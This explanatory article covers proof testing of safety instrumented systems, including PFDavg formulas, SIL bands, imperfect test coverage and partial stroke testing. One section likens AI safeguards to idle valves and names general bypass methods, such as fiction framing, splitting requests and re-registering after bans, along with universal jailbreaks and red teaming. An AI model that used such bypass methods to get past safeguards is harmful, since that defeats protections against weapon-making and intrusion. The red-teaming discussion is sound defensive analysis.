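# Proof testing, safeguard degradation and revalidation intervals

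## What a proof test is and why idle safeguards need one

A proof test is a periodic test of a safeguard that otherwise sits idle, done to find and repair hidden faults before an emergency. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a hazard or a misuse from causing harm, and many safeguards are idle almost all the time. An emergency shutdown valve on a gas pipeline is a typical example. It stands open for years and may have to close once, within seconds, because the pressure has risen too high.

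Ordinary running does not show whether the valve can still close, because an open valve passes gas equally well whether its closing mechanism is sound or seized. A control valve is easier to judge because it moves all day to keep the pressure steady, and if it sticks, the operators see the pressure drift. *SIL Calculations* (2024), a workshop presentation from the 61508 Association, a cross-industry group on safety standards, breaks down emergency shutdown valve failures using data from the OREDA reliability database. Failures to close make up 32 per cent of the total, internal leakage (the valve closes but gas still gets past) 15 per cent and delayed operation 11 per cent. Together these are more than half of all the failures, and none of them shows while the valve stands open.

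### Demands, failures and hidden failures

The valve is usually the last part of a chain that the standards call a safety instrumented system. A sensor measures something such as pressure or liquid level, a logic solver (in practice a small dedicated computer) determines whether the reading requires action, and a final element such as the valve acts. *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, two reliability engineers at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), uses a storage tank as an example. An ordinary control system regulates how the tank is filled. A separate safeguard, with its own level sensor, logic solver and shutdown valve, stands by in case the control system fails and the tank begins to overfill.

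The overfilling is a demand, an occasion when the safeguard has to work. The formal definition in NTNU's *Concepts and Requirements*, which summarizes a chapter of Rausand's textbook on safety-critical systems, also covers occasions when the safeguard can only limit the damage. For example, a fire that has already started is a demand on a sprinkler system.

Safeguards can fail in two ways. A safe failure makes the safeguard act when nothing is wrong, or at least does not stop it from acting when something is. For example, a shutdown valve might close during normal operation and stop production, which everyone notices. *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance from the British safety regulator HSE, calls such events spurious trips. They can still create danger. *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, by Lundteigen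 and Rausand, gives the example of a railway signalling system that trips for no reason. Staff then have to direct trains by hand for a while, and a human error in that period could send two trains into the same section of track.

A dangerous failure leaves the safeguard unable to act when a demand comes. Modern equipment detects some of these failures at once through automatic diagnostics and raises an alarm in the control room. The rest, called dangerous undetected failures, stay hidden until a test or a demand reveals them. The symbol λ stands for their rate, usually in failures per hour (the standards add the subscript DU).

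The share of dangerous failures that diagnostics detect depends on the component. In a worked example from the 61508 Association, they detect over 99 per cent for the logic solver's processor, about 62 per cent for a pressure sensor, and only 16 per cent for a valve with its actuator and pilot valve. A processor can check its own memory thousands of times a day, but checking whether a large valve will close mostly means closing it, which interrupts production. The valve assembly's undetected dangerous failures occur at a rate of 2.1 per million hours, or roughly one in 54 years of service.

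One failure in 54 years would be tolerable if somebody noticed it the same day. But a valve that fails unnoticed in its second year of service stays disabled, year after year, until something reveals the failure. According to HSE, the longer a safeguard goes without a test, the more likely it is that an undetected dangerous failure has already happened.

### What the test does

The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the probability that the safeguard could not do its job at a given moment. The name is slightly misleading because, as NTNU points out, PFD is not conditional on a demand arriving. A seized valve has failed whether or not it is needed that day. Because PFD rises between tests and falls after each one, engineers mostly use its average over time, PFDavg. For a single component that is tested regularly, PFDavg is about half the failure rate λ multiplied by the test interval.

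PFDavg can also be read as the share of time during which the safeguard is out of action, which many people find easier to understand. Lundteigen and Rausand convert a PFDavg of 0.0027 into an average of about 118 hours of downtime over five years. When hidden faults cause the downtime, nobody at the plant knows when it is happening.

The proof test limits how long such a state can last. IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries, defines it as a "periodic test performed to detect dangerous hidden failures", so that a repair can bring the system back to an "as new" condition or "as close as practical to this condition". Green and Bell (2017), in *Proof Testing*, quote the definition from the 2016 edition, which IEC (2026), the standards body that publishes it, still sells with an amendment of 2017. (IEC 61511 applies a more general parent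 standard, IEC 61508, to the process industries. A third edition of the parent should appear in early 2027, according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development*.)

The first edition of 2003, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety* (2009), defines a proof test as a test to reveal undetected faults so that the system can return to its "designed functionality". The newer definition adds that the test is periodic and that the faults it is meant to reveal are dangerous ones. Its phrase about practicality also allows for the fact that equipment does not always come back as good as new. Much of the later arithmetic depends on this allowance, since a test that misses some faults leaves them in place for the next interval.

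Nearly all proof tests end in a pass. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate that a component with a hidden failure rate of 2 per million hours, tested every year, goes through about 56 test intervals on average before the one in which it first fails. A technician could test the same valve for a whole career and never find it broken. A plant with 25 such components should expect to find a failure roughly every second year. The operator still learns from each pass that the valve worked on that date, which years of undisturbed gas flow could not have shown.

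### Safety integrity levels

The hazard determines how low PFDavg must be. The standards divide this requirement into four bands called safety integrity levels (SILs). Each band spans a factor of ten, and SIL 4 is the most demanding. The table combines the figures in Green and Bell with the hourly rates in NTNU, which apply to safeguards that must act often.

| SIL | PFDavg (low demand) | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour (high demand or continuous) |
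|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | over 10,000, up to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | over 1,000, up to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | over 100, up to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | over 10, up to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |

The risk reduction factor is 1 divided by PFDavg. Suppose the storage tank's control system fails once in ten years, and the tank starts to overfill each time. A safeguard with a PFDavg of 0.005 has a risk reduction factor of 200 and falls in the SIL 2 band. It fails to stop one overfilling in 200, so the tank overflows about once in 2,000 years.

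The band applies to the whole chain from sensor to valve, and the weakest part tends to determine it. In the 61508 Association's worked example, a pressure protection system with three sensors, a duplicated processor and two valves, PFDavg is 0.00129 with yearly tests, just inside SIL 2. The valves contribute about four-fifths of that, even though either one alone can stop the flow. SIL 4 is rare in the process industries, and the Bureau of Indian Standards text advises designers to avoid it where they reasonably can, because it is hard to achieve and harder to maintain over the life of a plant. It suggests they consider changing the process or adding other layers of protection, so that no single safeguard has to meet SIL 4.

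The calculated figures also leave out systematic failures, which have a definite cause in the design, software or operating procedures and can be removed only by changing that cause. The figures cover random hardware failures, which wear and corrosion produce at a fairly steady rate across many similar components, even though nobody can predict when a particular one will fail. If a programmer has entered the wrong pressure limit, the safeguard will fail at every demand that depends on that limit, and there is no failure rate to measure in advance. The standards address systematic failures by setting requirements for how people design, build and check the system, and these requirements become stricter as the SIL rises.

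### Low demand and high demand

PFDavg suits safeguards that rarely have to act. Under IEC 61508, a safeguard operates in low-demand mode if it has to act no more than once a year, and in high-demand mode if it has to act more often. In continuous mode, the safeguard is always needed as part of normal operation. Lundteigen and Rausand place most safeguards in the process industries in the low-demand group. Machinery controls and railway signals operate in high-demand or continuous mode.

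For high-demand and continuous operation, the usual measure is the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour (the last column of the table), because a demand is likely to occur before a proof test can find the fault. Suppose a safeguard develops a hidden dangerous fault once in 100 years on average and is proof tested every year. If demands come once in 20 years, a test will usually find the fault before a demand occurs. PFDavg is about 0.005, and an accident happens roughly once in 4,000 years. If demands come every day, the first demand after the fault occurs within 24 hours, long before the next test, and the accident rate rises to about one in 100 years, the same as the fault rate. Testing twice as often would halve the accident rate in the first case and barely change it in the second. The same equipment would be rated SIL 2 by PFDavg but SIL 1 by dangerous failures per hour.

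The line between low and high demand, at one demand a year, is a convention, and Lundteigen and Rausand pose its placement to their students as an open question. They add that the low-demand measure also works for part of the high-demand range. The important physical factor is how the time between demands compares with the time between tests.

Some safeguards also have to keep working once they have started. In NTNU's example, a fire pump fails to start at 2 per cent of fires. A fire lasts three hours on average, and the running pump fails at a rate of 0.01 per hour, which adds another 3 per cent. With a fire every 20 years, the pump fails to start or stops too early about once in 400 years. A test that only checked whether the pump starts would miss the risk of it stopping during a fire, which is the larger part of the total.

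### Safeguards on AI models

Developers of AI models use safeguards too, mainly against people who want a model's help to cause harm, such as by making a weapon or breaking into a computer network. Refusal training changes the model so that it declines such requests. Classifiers are separate programs, often smaller AI models, that sort text into permitted and prohibited. An input classifier checks the user's request before the model answers it, and an output classifier checks the answer and can block it. Monitoring uses automated searches or human reviewers to find patterns of use over a longer period that no single request would show, and the developer can ban accounts that show them. For all of these safeguards, a demand is an attempt at the misuse that the safeguard exists to stop.

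A bypass is any method of getting past an AI safeguard, such as disguising a request as fiction, splitting it into innocent-looking parts, or opening a new account after a ban. A universal jailbreak is a bypass that works across many harmful requests, so a user who has one doesn't need to start again for each question. To find bypasses before others do, developers and outside evaluators use a red team, which consists of people or programs assigned to look for them. A red team exercise is the closest thing an AI safeguard has to a proof test. Like a proof test, it shows only that the safeguard worked at the time, and only against the methods the team tried. A valve may stay in service long after its test while it corrodes, and a classifier may stay in use long after a red team exercise while other people keep looking for ways past it. How long does a passed test remain good evidence that the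 safeguard will work?

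## Calculating how the probability of failure rises between tests

The probability that a shutdown valve will fail when needed depends mainly on how often equipment of that kind develops hidden dangerous faults and how long ago the valve was last tested. Green and Bell give the example of a complete safeguard with one sensor, one logic solver and one valve. Its combined rate λ is 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous undetected failures per hour, which is 0.014 a year, or one failure in about 71 years.

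### From a failure rate to a probability

The usual calculation assumes that λ is constant. The 61508 Association's *Reliability and Availability* (2024) illustrates this with a population that nobody repairs, in which the number of failures per year stays proportional to the number of items still working. If 10,000 of Green and Bell's safeguards enter service on the same day, about 139 fail in the first year. Decades later, when only 5,000 still work, about 70 fail in a year. Fewer fail because fewer are left, but each one's chance of failing within a year is still 1.4 per cent.

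If n is the number still working, then dn/dt = −λn. The solution is n = N exp(−λt), where N is the starting number and exp(x) means the constant e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. Dividing by N gives the probability that any one safeguard still works at time t. The probability that it has failed is the remainder:

PFD(t) = 1 − exp(−λt)

Multiplying the failure rate by the time is simpler than using the exponential formula and gives almost the same result over short periods, but it overestimates the probability of failure over long ones. The 61508 Association illustrates this with human deaths. If people die at a rate of 2 per cent a year, multiplication gives someone a probability of 1.4 of dying within 70 years, which is impossible. This happens because multiplication counts people who have already died as if they could die again. For the 10,000 safeguards, multiplication gives 1,402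 failures in ten years, compared with 1,308 from the exponential formula.

Writing the exponential as a series shows when the shortcut is safe:

PFD(t) = λt − (λt)²/2 + (λt)³/6 − …

When λt is small, its square is much smaller, so PFD(t) is close to λt. Green and Bell accept this approximation for values below 0.1. At 0.1 it is about 5 per cent too high. It always overestimates PFD(t), so it never makes a safeguard look more reliable than the full formula does.

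A constant λ also implies that a ten-year-old safeguard that has just passed its test is no more likely to fail next year than a new one. Real equipment follows this only in the middle of its life. Manufacturing defects cause extra failures early on and wear causes more at the end, so a graph of the failure rate over time forms a "bathtub curve". Manufacturers of high-reliability equipment prevent many of the early failures by stress-testing it before delivery, for example at well above its maximum rated pressure. They also set a design life that ends before wear becomes important. If an operator keeps a valve beyond that point and its λ doubles, its PFDavg doubles too, even though the test schedule and the calculation on file haven't changed.

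### The sawtooth curve and its average

Suppose technicians test the safeguard at a regular interval τ and repair any fault they find. Immediately after each test the safeguard works, so PFD is zero. It then rises in an almost straight line to λτ just before the next test, and returns to zero after that test. Plotted over several years, the curve looks like the teeth of a saw, as the 61508 Association's *Reliability* (2024) shows. The return to zero assumes that the test finds every dangerous fault, but real tests often miss some.

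All the teeth are the same, so the average over many years equals the average over one interval. A straight line from 0 to λτ has an average of half its final height:

PFDavg = (1/τ) ∫₀^τ λt dt = λτ/2

Calculating from downtime gives the same answer. A fault is about equally likely to occur at any point in the interval, so on average it occurs halfway through and stays hidden for τ/2. With λ faults per hour and τ/2 hours of downtime for each, the safeguard is out of action for a fraction λτ/2 of the time.

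For yearly tests, τ is 8,760 hours and λτ is 0.014, so PFDavg is 0.0070. The table extends this calculation to longer intervals. The second column gives Green and Bell's figures, and the third and last columns use the exponential without the approximation.

| Test interval | PFDavg from λτ/2 | PFDavg, exact | SIL | PFD just before the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.0070 | 0.0070 | 2 | 0.014 |
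| 2 years | 0.014 | 0.014 | 1 | 0.028 |
| 5 years | 0.035 | 0.034 | 1 | 0.068 |
| 10 years | 0.070 | 0.067 | 1 | 0.131 |

Moving from yearly to two-yearly tests doubles PFDavg and lowers the safeguard from SIL 2 to SIL 1, with no change to the equipment. The boundary between the two levels is a test interval of 12,500 hours, or about 17 months. By the same calculation, testing at least every 52 days would bring PFDavg into the SIL 3 range, but IEC 61511 doesn't allow a SIL 3 rating for this design. *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) lists the standard's minimum hardware requirements. A SIL 3 safeguard must still work after one device has failed, and a chain of single devices can't do that however often technicians test it.

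With ten-yearly tests, λτ is 0.14, which is above Green and Bell's limit for the approximation. The error is still small (0.070 instead of 0.067) and the SIL stays the same. For much longer intervals or much less reliable equipment, λτ/2 can exceed 1, which is impossible for a probability. If λτ were 3, λτ/2 would be 1.5, while the exact average, 1 − (1 − exp(−λτ))/(λτ), would be 0.68.

Uncertainty about λ usually matters far more than the approximation. Failure data come from many sites with different temperatures, fluids and maintenance. According to the 61508 Association, rates for similar components often vary by up to a factor of three in either direction. For the example with yearly tests, that puts PFDavg between 0.0023 (SIL 2) and 0.021 (SIL 1). The association adds that industrial databases tend to overstate λ because they often include failures not caused by random hardware faults.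 This makes the calculated PFDavg more cautious, but 0.0070 still does not establish SIL 2 with much confidence until the site's own test records support the rate.

### Average and peak

Even if λ is exactly right, the safeguard in the example spends more than a quarter of each year above the SIL 2 limit of 0.01. Its momentary PFD passes that limit about 8.6 months after each test and reaches 0.014, twice the average, just before the next one. With ten-yearly tests, PFD passes 0.1, the upper limit of SIL 1, after about seven and a half years and stays above it until the next test.

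The standards use the average because it gives the right number of accidents over the long run, provided demands are equally likely at any time of year, but some demands are seasonal. Suppose technicians test the safeguard at the end of March, and demands come only between January and March, when pipes freeze. The average PFD over those three months is 0.0123, or 1.75 times the yearly average. If the technicians move the test to the end of December, the average for those months falls to 0.0018. The number of tests and the official PFDavg are unchanged, but the safeguard is about one-seventh as likely to fail when a demand comes.

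The average also obscures how unevenly downtime is spread across years. A PFDavg of 0.0070 corresponds to an average of 61 hours a year, but about 70 years out of 71 have no hidden fault at all. In the remaining year, the fault has been present for about six months on average when the test finds it, according to a formula that Lundteigen and Rausand derive for the downtime before a failed test. After a failed test, the operator should therefore ask what could have happened at the plant over the preceding months.

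### Repair time and the whole chain

The sawtooth curve treats repair as instantaneous. If the plant keeps running while technicians wait for parts, the safeguard is still out of action, and this known downtime adds to the hidden downtime:

PFDavg = λ(τ/2 + MTTR)

MTTR is the mean time to restoration, counted here from the moment the test finds the fault. The 61508 Association assumes 8 hours for electronic parts and 120 hours for a valve assembly. Many engineers leave the MTTR term out because it is small. In Green and Bell's example, 120 hours would add 0.0002 to a PFDavg of 0.0070. Faults that diagnostics detect at once add a similar term, their rate multiplied by MTTR, with no τ/2 because they are found without waiting for a test. IEC 61508 presents these terms in a more complicated form, as a "channel equivalent mean down time", but for a single device it multiplies out to the same sum.

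Repair time matters more where access is difficult. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a safety valve in a subsea oil or gas well, with a λ of 8 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, tested every six months. If it fails, the operator has to hire a special vessel or rig, and the repair takes a month. Hidden faults contribute 0.0175 to PFDavg and repairs contribute 0.0058, a quarter of the total. With monthly tests the hidden part would fall to 0.0029, but the repair part would stay at 0.0058, because finding a fault earlier doesn't shorten the repair. The repair part disappears only if the operator stops production until the valve works again.

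Green and Bell's λ already covers the whole chain. When engineers have a separate failure rate for each part, they calculate PFDavg for each and add the results, because the safeguard fails if any one part fails. The sum double-counts cases in which two parts have failed at once, but this error is negligible when the probabilities are small. An event that disables several parts together, such as a loss of power, needs its own term in the sum.

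Lundteigen and colleagues use illustrative failure rates of 1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour for a sensor, 1 × 10⁻⁷ for a logic solver and 3 × 10⁻⁶ for a valve. With yearly tests, the three parts contribute 0.0044, 0.0004 and 0.0131 to the probability of failure, for a total of 0.0180, which is SIL 1. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example*, an appendix to the regulator's guidance, uses a formula with a separate test interval for each part, so an operator can see where extra tests would help most. Testing the sensor every three months and the rest yearly reduces the total only to 0.0147. Testing the valve every three months instead reduces it to 0.0081, which is SIL 2.

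### Two redundant channels

Many safeguards have two channels, such as two shutdown valves on the same pipe, where either one can stop the flow. Both must fail before the safeguard fails. If they fail independently, the probability at time t is (λt)², and the average over the interval is:

PFDavg = (1/τ) ∫₀^τ (λt)² dt = (λτ)²/3

The safeguard's probability of failure grows with the square of the test interval, so doubling the interval quadruples the probability. If each channel has the λ from the main example, the probability is 0.000065 with yearly tests and 0.00026 with tests every two years.

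Squaring the single-channel average gives (λτ)²/4, which is too low when technicians test both channels on the same day. Both channels then reach their highest PFD at the same time, and the 61508 Association calculates that this raises the average by a factor of 4/3. If technicians test the channels half an interval apart, one channel has always been tested within the last half interval, and the average falls to 5/6 of the squared figure. The association notes that sites rarely stagger their tests.

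The calculation leaves out failures that disable both channels together, which often account for most of the probability of failure. If 10 per cent of failures are of this kind, they add about 0.0007 to that probability with yearly tests, more than ten times the contribution from independent failures. Their contribution only doubles when the test interval doubles.

Repairs can also cancel much of the benefit of a second channel. Lundteigen and Rausand consider two channels, each with a failure rate λ of 1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, with yearly tests and a repair time of one month. Hidden faults contribute 0.000026 to the average probability of failure on demand. If technicians disconnect both channels whenever they repair one, and the plant keeps running, repairs contribute 0.0015, nearly sixty times as much.

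### From PFDavg to accident frequency

The accident frequency is PFDavg multiplied by the demand rate D (in demands per year). If Green and Bell's safeguard faces one demand in ten years and technicians test it yearly, the frequency is 0.1 × 0.0070 = 0.0007 a year, or about one accident in 1,430 years. Testing every two years raises the frequency to about one accident in 710 years.

Multiplying the demand rate by the average probability of failure on demand gives the accident rate only if demands are rare compared with tests. With ten demands a year, the product is one accident in 14 years, but the safeguard develops a dangerous fault only once in 71 years. Accidents cannot be more frequent than dangerous failures, as Lundteigen and Rausand note for high-demand safeguards. The product is too high because it counts another accident at every demand until the next test, as if nobody repaired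 the safeguard after the first one.

Analog Devices' *hazardous event rate*, an article by the semiconductor manufacturer, gives a formula without this problem, the Henley–Kumamoto equation. For a safeguard made of single devices it is approximately:

accident frequency = λ × (1 − exp(−Dτ/2))

On average, a hidden fault occurs τ/2 before the next test. The expression in brackets is the probability of at least one demand in that time. The table applies both methods to the main example with yearly tests.

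| Demands | D × τ | Simple product: one accident in | Henley–Kumamoto: one accident in | Faults that a demand finds first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 100 years | 0.01 | 14,300 years | 14,300 years | 0.5% |
| Once in 10 years | 0.1 | 1,430 years | 1,460 years | 5% |
| Once a year | 1 | 143 years | 181 years | 39% |
| Ten times a year | 10 | 14 years | 72 years | 99% |

HSE's rule of thumb is that D × τ should be much smaller than 1, so that a proof test finds a dangerous failure before a real demand does. The last column shows that at one demand per interval, about two faults in five lead to an accident before a technician can find them. At ten demands, almost all of them do, and the tests prevent hardly any accidents. The simple product overstates the accident frequency in these cases, so an operator relying on it will not think the plant is safer than it is, but may wrongly conclude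 that the tests are useful. Where a test checks only part of the equipment, HSE applies the rule to the interval between full tests.

A safeguard can meet the formal definition of low demand and still break this rule. The 2001 edition of IEC 61508, which HSE cites, allowed at most one demand a year and two demands per test interval. Current editions have dropped the second limit, which Lundteigen and colleagues call outdated. A safeguard with one demand a year and a test every four years therefore counts as low demand, but by the Henley–Kumamoto equation, a demand would find about 86 per cent of its faults before a test did. Even under the old limit of two demands per test interval, the figure could reach 63 per cent.

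More frequent tests can restore the margin only up to a point. Lundteigen and colleagues consider a drum that collects gas on its way to a flare. The safeguard has to open the drum's outlet when the pressure gets too high, and a backup mechanical device opens if the safeguard fails. To keep the accident frequency below one in 10,000 years, the safeguard needs a test every 2,439 hours (about 100 days) if there are two demands a year, and every 244 hours (about ten days) if there are twenty. If the tolerable accident frequency were ten times lower, twenty demands a year would require almost daily tests. Lundteigen and colleagues regard such schedules as unrealistic and expect the tests themselves to wear out the equipment.

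They recommend a strategy that also gives credit for successful responses to real demands, because each such response shows that the safeguard worked at that time. Industry guidance does not yet explain how to calculate that credit, and they ask for a common method. In *Demand rate and risk reduction for safety instrumented systems*, Hokstad derives one approximation that treats every demand as a functional test, so the average PFD depends on the demand rate.

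## Estimating what a proof test cannot find

Few proof tests find every dangerous fault. A technician who closes a shutdown valve and watches the position indicator will notice a seized valve, but not a damaged seat that lets gas leak past the closed valve. The damage remains through every later test until somebody overhauls or replaces the valve, or an emergency reveals it. Faults that the proof test cannot reveal are called residual faults.

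*PFD Calculation Considering Imperfect Proof Tests* (Gabriel, Hildebrandt and Menck, 2016) calls the assumption of a perfect test "overly optimistic" for many applications. *An Examination of the Effectiveness of Proof Testing Regimes* (Kriescher, 2025), a doctoral thesis on emergency shutdown valves, reports that many operators ignore the limits of their tests when they calculate PFDavg, and that early editions of the international standards did too. The 61508 Association added residual failures to its calculation tool after regulators became interested in them.

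### The two-term formula

Proof test coverage, C, is the share of dangerous undetected failures, by rate, that the test can reveal. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, use it to split the failure rate λ in two. Faults that the test can reveal occur at the rate Cλ, and residual faults at the rate (1 − C)λ. Suppose technicians test the safeguard at the interval τ and overhaul or replace it at a longer interval T, which removes every fault. A fault that the test can reveal stays hidden for τ/2 on average, and a residual fault for T/2, so:

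PFDavg = C·λτ/2 + (1 − C)·λT/2

Green and Bell's safeguard, with a λ of 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, has a PFDavg of 0.0070 with a perfect test every year. If the test covers 90 per cent of failures and the overhaul comes after ten years, PFDavg rises to 0.0133 and the safeguard drops from SIL 2 to SIL 1. The one fault in ten that the test misses stays hidden for five years on average instead of six months, so these residual faults cause slightly more than half of the downtime. The table shows how the two terms change with the schedule.

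| Coverage | Test interval | Overhaul interval | First term | Second term | PFDavg | SIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 year | any | 0.0070 | 0 | 0.0070 | 2 |
| 90% | 1 year | 10 years | 0.0063 | 0.0070 | 0.0133 | 1 |
| 90% | 6 months | 10 years | 0.0032 | 0.0070 | 0.0102 | 1 |
| 90% | 1 month | 10 years | 0.0005 | 0.0070 | 0.0075 | 2 |
| 90% | 1 year | 5 years | 0.0063 | 0.0035 | 0.0098 | 2 |
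| 90% | 1 year | 20 years | 0.0063 | 0.0140 | 0.0203 | 1 |

Testing twice as often still leaves PFDavg just above the SIL 2 limit of 0.01. With a ten-year overhaul, no test schedule can bring it below 0.0070, because the second term does not contain τ. One extra overhaul after five years lowers PFDavg more than ten extra tests over the ten years. Gabriel and colleagues give one to three years as the typical test interval in the process industries, and 15 to 20 years as a reasonable interval for overhaul or replacement. If the equipment is never overhauled, T becomes the life of the plant, which they put at 30 to 40 years. At 40 years, PFDavg would be 0.034, nearly five times the figure for a perfect test.

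PFD still rises between tests and falls after each one, but its low points climb from year to year. Immediately after a test, PFD equals the probability that a residual fault has appeared since the last overhaul, which grows by 0.0014 a year in the example with 90 per cent coverage and yearly tests. From the eighth test onwards, PFD exceeds the SIL 2 limit even immediately after the safeguard passes. It peaks at 0.027 just before the ten-year overhaul. Average PFD rises from 0.0070 in the first year to 0.0196 in the tenth.

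Green and Bell calculate how coverage affects a more reliable component, which has a λ of 1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour and is tested yearly. Each figure below is the average PFD since the component entered service.

| Coverage | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.00044 | 0.00044 | 0.00044 |
| 90% | 0.00044 | 0.00061 | 0.00083 |
| 80% | 0.00044 | 0.00079 | 0.00123 |
| 70% | 0.00044 | 0.00096 | 0.00162 |
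| 60% | 0.00044 | 0.00114 | 0.00201 |
| 50% | 0.00044 | 0.00131 | 0.00241 |

Coverage makes no difference in the first year, because no test has taken place yet. After ten years, a component with 80 per cent coverage or less is no longer in the SIL 3 band. The test records would not show this, because the test cannot find the faults responsible.

A second channel helps less than it would with perfect tests, because both channels accumulate residual faults. For two channels with the λ from the main example, 90 per cent coverage, yearly tests and a ten-year overhaul, Rausand and Lundteigen's formula gives a PFDavg of 0.00024, compared with 0.000065 for perfect tests. If 10 per cent of failures disable both channels together, those failures contribute 0.0013, compared with 0.0007 for perfect tests, which moves the pair from the SIL 3 range to SIL 2.

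### Blind spots and random misses

Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Testing and Maintenance*, define coverage slightly differently, as the probability that a test will reveal a fault that is present when the test begins. This definition can lead to a different result. If a test misses one fault in ten at random, the next test will probably find any fault it missed, so the average fault stays hidden for about 0.6 of an interval instead of 0.5. PFDavg for Green and Bell's safeguard would then be 0.0086, still within SIL 2.

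The two-term formula assumes a blind spot, meaning that the same kinds of fault escape every test. More frequent testing reduces the effect of random misses but does not find faults in a blind spot. On the same yearly schedule, a test with "90 per cent coverage" can therefore give a PFDavg of 0.0086 if its misses are random or 0.0133 if they come from a blind spot, so anyone judging the schedule needs to know which kind of miss the percentage describes.

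### Why tests are incomplete

Testing would destroy some equipment. HSE gives the example of canisters of explosion suppression powder. Other tests would expose workers to toxic materials or dangerous pressure, or are impossible while the plant is running.

Redundancy can also hide a fault. Lundteigen and Rausand describe a shutdown valve that receives signals from two separate safety systems, each through its own solenoid valve (a small electrically operated valve that moves the main valve). If the main valve closes during a test, technicians cannot always tell whether both solenoid valves responded or only one. The shutdown valve can therefore pass the test when one of its two means of closing has failed.

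Test conditions often differ from those of a real demand. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of fire detectors on an offshore platform, which nobody wants to test by starting a fire. For valves, the most important difference is often pressure. Chemical Processing's *Are You Adequately Testing Automated Valves?* (2020), an article about the work of an International Society of Automation group, explains this in terms of margin, the force the actuator can exert minus the force required to move the valve. Deposits on the valve increase the force required, and worn seals in the actuator reduce the force available. A valve with little margin left may close easily at the low pressure of a test and then fail to close fully in an emergency.

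Technicians can also leave part of the chain out of the test. Green and Bell mention impulse lines, the narrow tubes that carry the process pressure to a sensor. If the technician applies a test pressure at the sensor, the sensor will respond correctly even if solid deposits in the tube would block a real rise in pressure from reaching it.

Even a full-closure test may not show that a valve has closed completely or that it seals. According to Kriescher, technicians usually infer full closure from a position indicator or limit switches, without directly confirming that the ball inside the valve has turned all the way. Most companies do not test for leakage, and those that do typically use a pressure far below the operating pressure.

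Whether the missing leak test matters depends on the valve's purpose. Kriescher observes that company standards often demand a completely tight seal when reducing the flow would be enough to prevent the accident. If a small leak would not stop the safeguard from doing its job, it is not a dangerous failure and does not belong in the coverage calculation. Engineers therefore have to define a successful closure before they can calculate what share of failures a test finds.

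Finally, equipment can fail in ways that nobody has listed. No test procedure is designed to find these failures, although a realistic enough test may reveal some by accident.

### Partial stroke testing

In Lundteigen and Rausand's terminology, an imperfect test misses some of the faults it was meant to find, either because its conditions differ from those of a real demand or because of weaknesses in how people carry it out. A partial test looks for only some kinds of fault by design, usually so that production can continue. It can also be imperfect if it misses some of those faults.

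The usual example is partial stroke testing, in which technicians or an automatic device move a valve through 5 to 20 per cent of its travel and then return it. The test hardly disturbs the flow and shows that the valve is not stuck, but it does not show whether the valve would close completely, close in time or seal properly.

HSE works through an example with a valve that has four groups of failures. It warns that the figures are only illustrative.

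| Failure mode | Failures per year | Revealed by a partial stroke test? |
|---|---|---|
| Solenoid fails to vent | 0.005 | Yes |
| Valve sticks open | 0.004 | Yes |
| Valve does not fully close, or leaks | 0.001 | No |
| Other unknown failures | 0.006 | No |
| Total | 0.016 | |

If the plant shuts down for a full test every four years and does no partial tests, PFDavg is 0.016 × 4/2 = 0.032. Adding a partial stroke test every three months changes the calculation to:

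PFDavg = 0.009 × 0.25/2 + 0.007 × 4/2 = 0.001 + 0.014 = 0.015

The partial tests more than halve PFDavg. But even hourly partial tests could not reduce it below 0.014, the contribution of the faults that only the full test reveals. To reach SIL 2, the operator would also have to run the full test about every two and a half years.

Unknown failures account for 0.012 of the PFDavg of 0.014. HSE's calculation assumes that the full test finds all of them, which is optimistic because nobody could have designed the test to find failures they didn't know about. If the test found only half, and the rest remained until the operator replaced the valve after 20 years, PFDavg would be 0.039 even with quarterly partial tests, which is worse than the original figure without partial tests.

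Operators can use partial tests to improve safety, by keeping the same interval between full tests so that PFDavg falls, or to save money, by lengthening the interval until PFDavg returns to its old value. In HSE's example, quarterly partial tests would let the operator extend the interval from four years to nearly nine with PFDavg still at 0.032. Almost all of that figure would then come from the estimated rates of faults that partial tests cannot find. Rausand and Lundteigen warn that these rates may increase if the valve rarely closes fully.

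Partial tests also add wear, especially to the solenoid valves. With some designs, an operator has to hold a switch during the test, and Kriescher notes that holding it too long can let the valve disturb the process and possibly shut the plant down. Other designs use a mechanical stop to limit the valve's movement, so the valve cannot close if an emergency occurs during the test.

Partial tests also change the coverage of the full test. *Why does my proof test coverage change with partial stroke testing*, from the safety consultancy exida, gives the example of a full test with 60 per cent coverage, which reveals 1,188 failures per billion hours and leaves 792 hidden. Suppose partial tests already find 600 of the 1,188. The full test can then find 588 of the remaining 1,380, so its coverage falls to 43 per cent, although the test has not changed and the same 792 remain hidden. An engineer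 who kept using 60 per cent would calculate that only 552 remained hidden, and would underestimate PFDavg.

### How engineers estimate coverage

Rausand and Lundteigen describe a method for partial stroke tests that starts from a list of the ways in which the valve can fail. Engineers give each failure mode a weight, which is its share of all dangerous undetected failures. They then estimate its revealability, the chance that the movement of the valve during the test would reveal it. They multiply the two figures for each mode, add up the results and multiply the total by the reliability of the test, which expresses how far its reported result can be trusted:

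coverage = test reliability × sum of (weight × revealability)

In their example, the weights come from the OREDA database combined with expert judgement.

| Failure mode | Weight | Revealability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not start to move | 32% | 100% | 32% |
| Starts but does not reach the end | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Starts late | 16% | 100% | 16% |
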